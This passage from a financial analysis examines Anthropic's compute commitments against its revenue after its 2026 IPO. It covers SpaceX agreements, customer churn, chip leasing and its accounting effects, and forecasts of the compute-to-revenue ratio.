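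SpaceX is probably the largest uncertainty. At the full fee of about $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would owe it $31 billion from December to September. If the $69.8 billion includes all of that, leaving both agreements at the earliest possible dates would save at least $12.4 billion, the fees for June to September. If it includes only the months to which Anthropic is firmly committed, staying would add about the same amount. With revenue of $120 billion, the ratio could be anywhere from 48 cents to 68. (The lower figure assumes that Anthropic could earn the same revenue without SpaceX's chips.)

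The payments are also likely to grow during the year. Estimates for the fourth quarter of 2026 ranged from $11.7 billion to $14.5 billion, which would leave about $18 billion to $19 billion for each of the next three quarters, nearly twice the third-quarter bill. The ratio could therefore look fine in the fourth quarter and rise in the spring.

After the first 12 months, about $378 billion of the $447.5 billion remains for the 39 months to the end of 2030, or $116 billion a year. To keep the ratio at 58 cents over that period, Anthropic would need even more revenue, about $200 billion a year, even if it signed no more contracts.

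Anthropic will almost certainly sign more compute contracts. PitchBook (2026) calculated that the company's May valuation assumed revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. The valuation also assumed a compute ratio of 50 to 60 cents per dollar of revenue. Together, these assumptions put the 2030 compute bill between about $170 billion and $270 billion, well above the average of $116 billion a year that Anthropic has contracted.

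### Customers who can leave

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees, and many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, according to Sacra. Even if Anthropic earned all of that within a year, the revenue would cover only a fifth of the $69.8 billion.

This comparison is too harsh. Customers without long contracts often stay, and Anthropic's existing customers have greatly increased their spending. Contracted revenue also rose by $3 billion in the third quarter. Kahn reports that Anthropic is offering companies cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments. These contracts make revenue more predictable, but the discounts raise the ratio. If every customer had paid 10% less for the same usage in the third quarter, the ratio would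 have been 65 cents instead of 58.

The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, though none accounted for more than 10%. Their share was 21% in the third quarter. If all five had left and the compute bill had stayed the same, the ratio would have been 74 cents.

Anthropic competes with some of its customers, which gives them a reason to leave. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Other companies can build on openly available models, as the code-editor company Cursor did with a Chinese model from Moonshot AI.

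### The share sale buys time

Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, but the final IPO price was $83. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

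The offering doesn't affect the compute ratio, because money from investors isn't revenue. It does affect how long Anthropic could survive a high one. Together with the $132 billion it already held in cash and short-term investments, the $81.3 billion raised would cover a little under half of the commitments due before 2031. (Some of the $81.3 billion may have gone to existing shareholders who sold in the offering.)

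Suppose revenue stayed at $81 billion for a year and costs other than compute, stock-based pay and donations remained at 27 cents per dollar of revenue. With a compute bill of $69.8 billion, Anthropic would lose about $11 billion before stock-based pay. It could afford that loss for a year, but if revenue didn't grow, it couldn't afford the rising commitments of later years.

### How Anthropic hopes to lower its costs

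Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open. Part of this capacity will come from a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that outside partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, and that Anthropic leases the compute from them. Payments under the five-year leases total $125.2 billion before interest. The arrangement also makes Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it.

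Published prices allow a rough estimate of the saving. 22V Research puts recent deals for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at about $16 million per megawatt a year. A "powered shell", a building with an electricity connection but no chips, costs about $2 million per megawatt a year. According to Epoch AI, $34.5 billion of debt financed more than a gigawatt of Google-designed chips for Anthropic, or at most $34.5 million per megawatt. Over a five-year lease, that is about $7 million a year. With the shell and an assumed $2 million for interest and electricity, the total is about $11 million a year, roughly 30% less than the Vera Rubin price.

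The actual saving could be much smaller. One chip can produce more tokens per megawatt than another, and the debt may not have covered the full price of the hardware. Anthropic would also take on some of the costs and risks that a cloud provider includes in its price.

A 30% saving would still make a large difference. Parekh reports plans to expand from 5 gigawatts in 2026 to more than 15 in 2028. At a constant cost per megawatt, the compute bill would triple, and so would the revenue needed to keep the ratio steady. If every megawatt cost 30% less, revenue would only have to roughly double.

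Someone also has to pay for leased chips up front. In the financing that Epoch AI describes, investors lend to a separate company, which buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic, and repays the debt from the rent. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, backs $30 billion of the $34.5 billion financing if Anthropic defaults. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* gives a slightly lower maximum of $29 billion, from Broadcom's quarterly report.

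A second deal of this kind, announced on 26 October, is worth $63 billion. Four financial firms will fund the company that buys the chips, and deliveries begin in 2027, according to Dina. Broadcom has again agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults.

Broadcom's guarantee protects the lenders, but Anthropic still owes the full rent. The guarantee can save Anthropic money by lowering the interest rate, but probably not much. If it lowered the rate on $63 billion by two percentage points, the first-year saving would be about $1.3 billion, less than 2% of the $69.8 billion. The guarantee probably matters more because it makes investors willing to lend such large sums at all.

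### Leasing can lower the ratio without saving money

When Anthropic rents compute as a cloud service, the whole fee is an operating expense. That can change when it leases or buys the chips.

American accounting rules generally treat a lease that covers most of an asset's useful life as a finance lease. Five-year chip leases could well qualify. The company would then record the chips as an asset and spread their cost over the lease as amortisation. It would record the rest of the lease payments as interest, which it subtracts only after calculating operating income.

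Suppose a company with $50 of annual revenue uses chips worth $100 and pays $25 a year for them over five years. The implied interest rate is about 8%.

| Arrangement | Operating expense in the first year | Interest in the first year | Compute ratio without interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | $25 | None | 50 cents |
| Finance lease | $20 | About $8 | 40 cents |
| Purchase, with chips expected to last six years | About $17 | Depends on borrowing | 33 cents |

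The first two companies pay the same amount of cash, but their ratios differ by 10 cents. The third row also depends on how long the owner expects its chips to stay useful, which is hard to judge when better ones appear every year.

Whether this affects Anthropic's reported ratio depends on how it classifies the leases and whether it counts their interest as compute expense. If it treats the Anthropic Direct leases as finance leases and pays 8%, interest would average about $6 billion a year. On annual revenue of $145 billion, excluding that interest from compute expense would lower the ratio by about 4 cents. Reported operating cash flow would also be higher, because most of each payment would count as debt repayment. A fair comparison with 2026 would add the interest back.

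### The case for a low ratio

The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* argues that every server Anthropic starts up sooner "could be wildly profitable". This makes sense when customers want more Claude than Anthropic can supply. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $6.79 in revenue for each dollar of cost of revenue.

The weakness in this argument is that Anthropic uses most of its compute for research. If it divides new servers the same way, their revenue has to cover the research as well. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent an additional 80 cents on compute for each additional dollar of revenue. That figure may have been unusually high, but adding compute at that rate is far from wildly profitable.

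Mowshowitz blames the third-quarter slowdown largely on Claude having become less attractive relative to its competitors, and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. October's 14% jump fits his prediction, though one month is weak evidence. He also expects Anthropic to need even more compute than it has ordered, so faster growth wouldn't necessarily lower the ratio.

Amodei offers a different reason for confidence. In December 2025 he said that Anthropic plans its capacity for weak demand, near the 10th percentile of possible outcomes, according to EconoTimes. If it still does, revenue should usually exceed the plan and push the ratio down. With other costs at their third-quarter level, Anthropic would break even before stock-based pay at a ratio of about 73 cents, which requires revenue growth of roughly 15% a quarter. Growth of 15% is a plausible poor outcome for a company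 that has just grown by 47%.

The commitments have also become smaller relative to sales. When Amodei spoke, Anthropic expected to spend $180 billion on servers by 2029, about 20 times its run rate at the time. The commitments due before 2031 are about five and a half times the October run rate. But growth gets harder as a company gets larger. Growing by 15% a quarter would have added about $0.3 billion of quarterly revenue at the end of 2025 and would add $2.5 billion now.

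### The case for a higher ratio

Kahn and his colleague Sebastian Herrera emphasise that Anthropic has fixed costs but customers who can leave. The ratio could rise even if those customers stay with Claude. After a year of 10% quarterly growth, which would be excellent for almost any other company, Anthropic's ratio would be 81 cents.

Anthropic can respond by leaving the SpaceX agreements, using its own spare chips for research and delaying new contracts. Amazon and Google are large shareholders as well as suppliers, so they would have a reason to renegotiate before the payments Anthropic owes them endangered the company. None of this would lower the ratio quickly, because most of the next year's compute bill is already fixed.

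*Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) calls the prospectus a "cost-of-compute story" and warns that AI could become a commodity, a product that customers buy mainly on price. Anthropic would then have to pass its savings on to customers, so cheaper chips would no longer lower the ratio. So far, customers have been willing to pay more for better models, and the third quarter's price cuts were small, but Anthropic has to renew its advantage with each new model.

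The sceptics seem right that the ratio will rise, but their worst outcomes would require a much sharper slowdown than any seen so far. If revenue grows by 15% to 26% a quarter, the contracted bill alone would come to 56 to 72 cents per dollar of revenue in the year to September 2027, and some new spending is also likely. A ratio in the 60s therefore seems more likely than one in the 40s, although another surge in demand like that of early 2026 would overturn this forecast.

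### Signs to look for in 2027

| Observation | Suggests a ratio below 58 cents | Suggests a ratio above 58 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth per quarter | Stays above about 25% | Falls well below 25% |
| Short-term share of the compute bill | Falls from 51% | Stays near half |
| SpaceX agreements | Anthropic leaves as cheaper chips arrive | Anthropic keeps them and adds new capacity |
| Broadcom-built chips | Arrive on schedule | Arrive late |
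| Further price cuts | Usage rises by more than enough to make up for them | Revenue growth slows |

The SpaceX decision could come first, as early as January. Anthropic might leave because it has cheaper chips or because it has too few customers, and only the revenue growth reported for the same months would show which reason applied.
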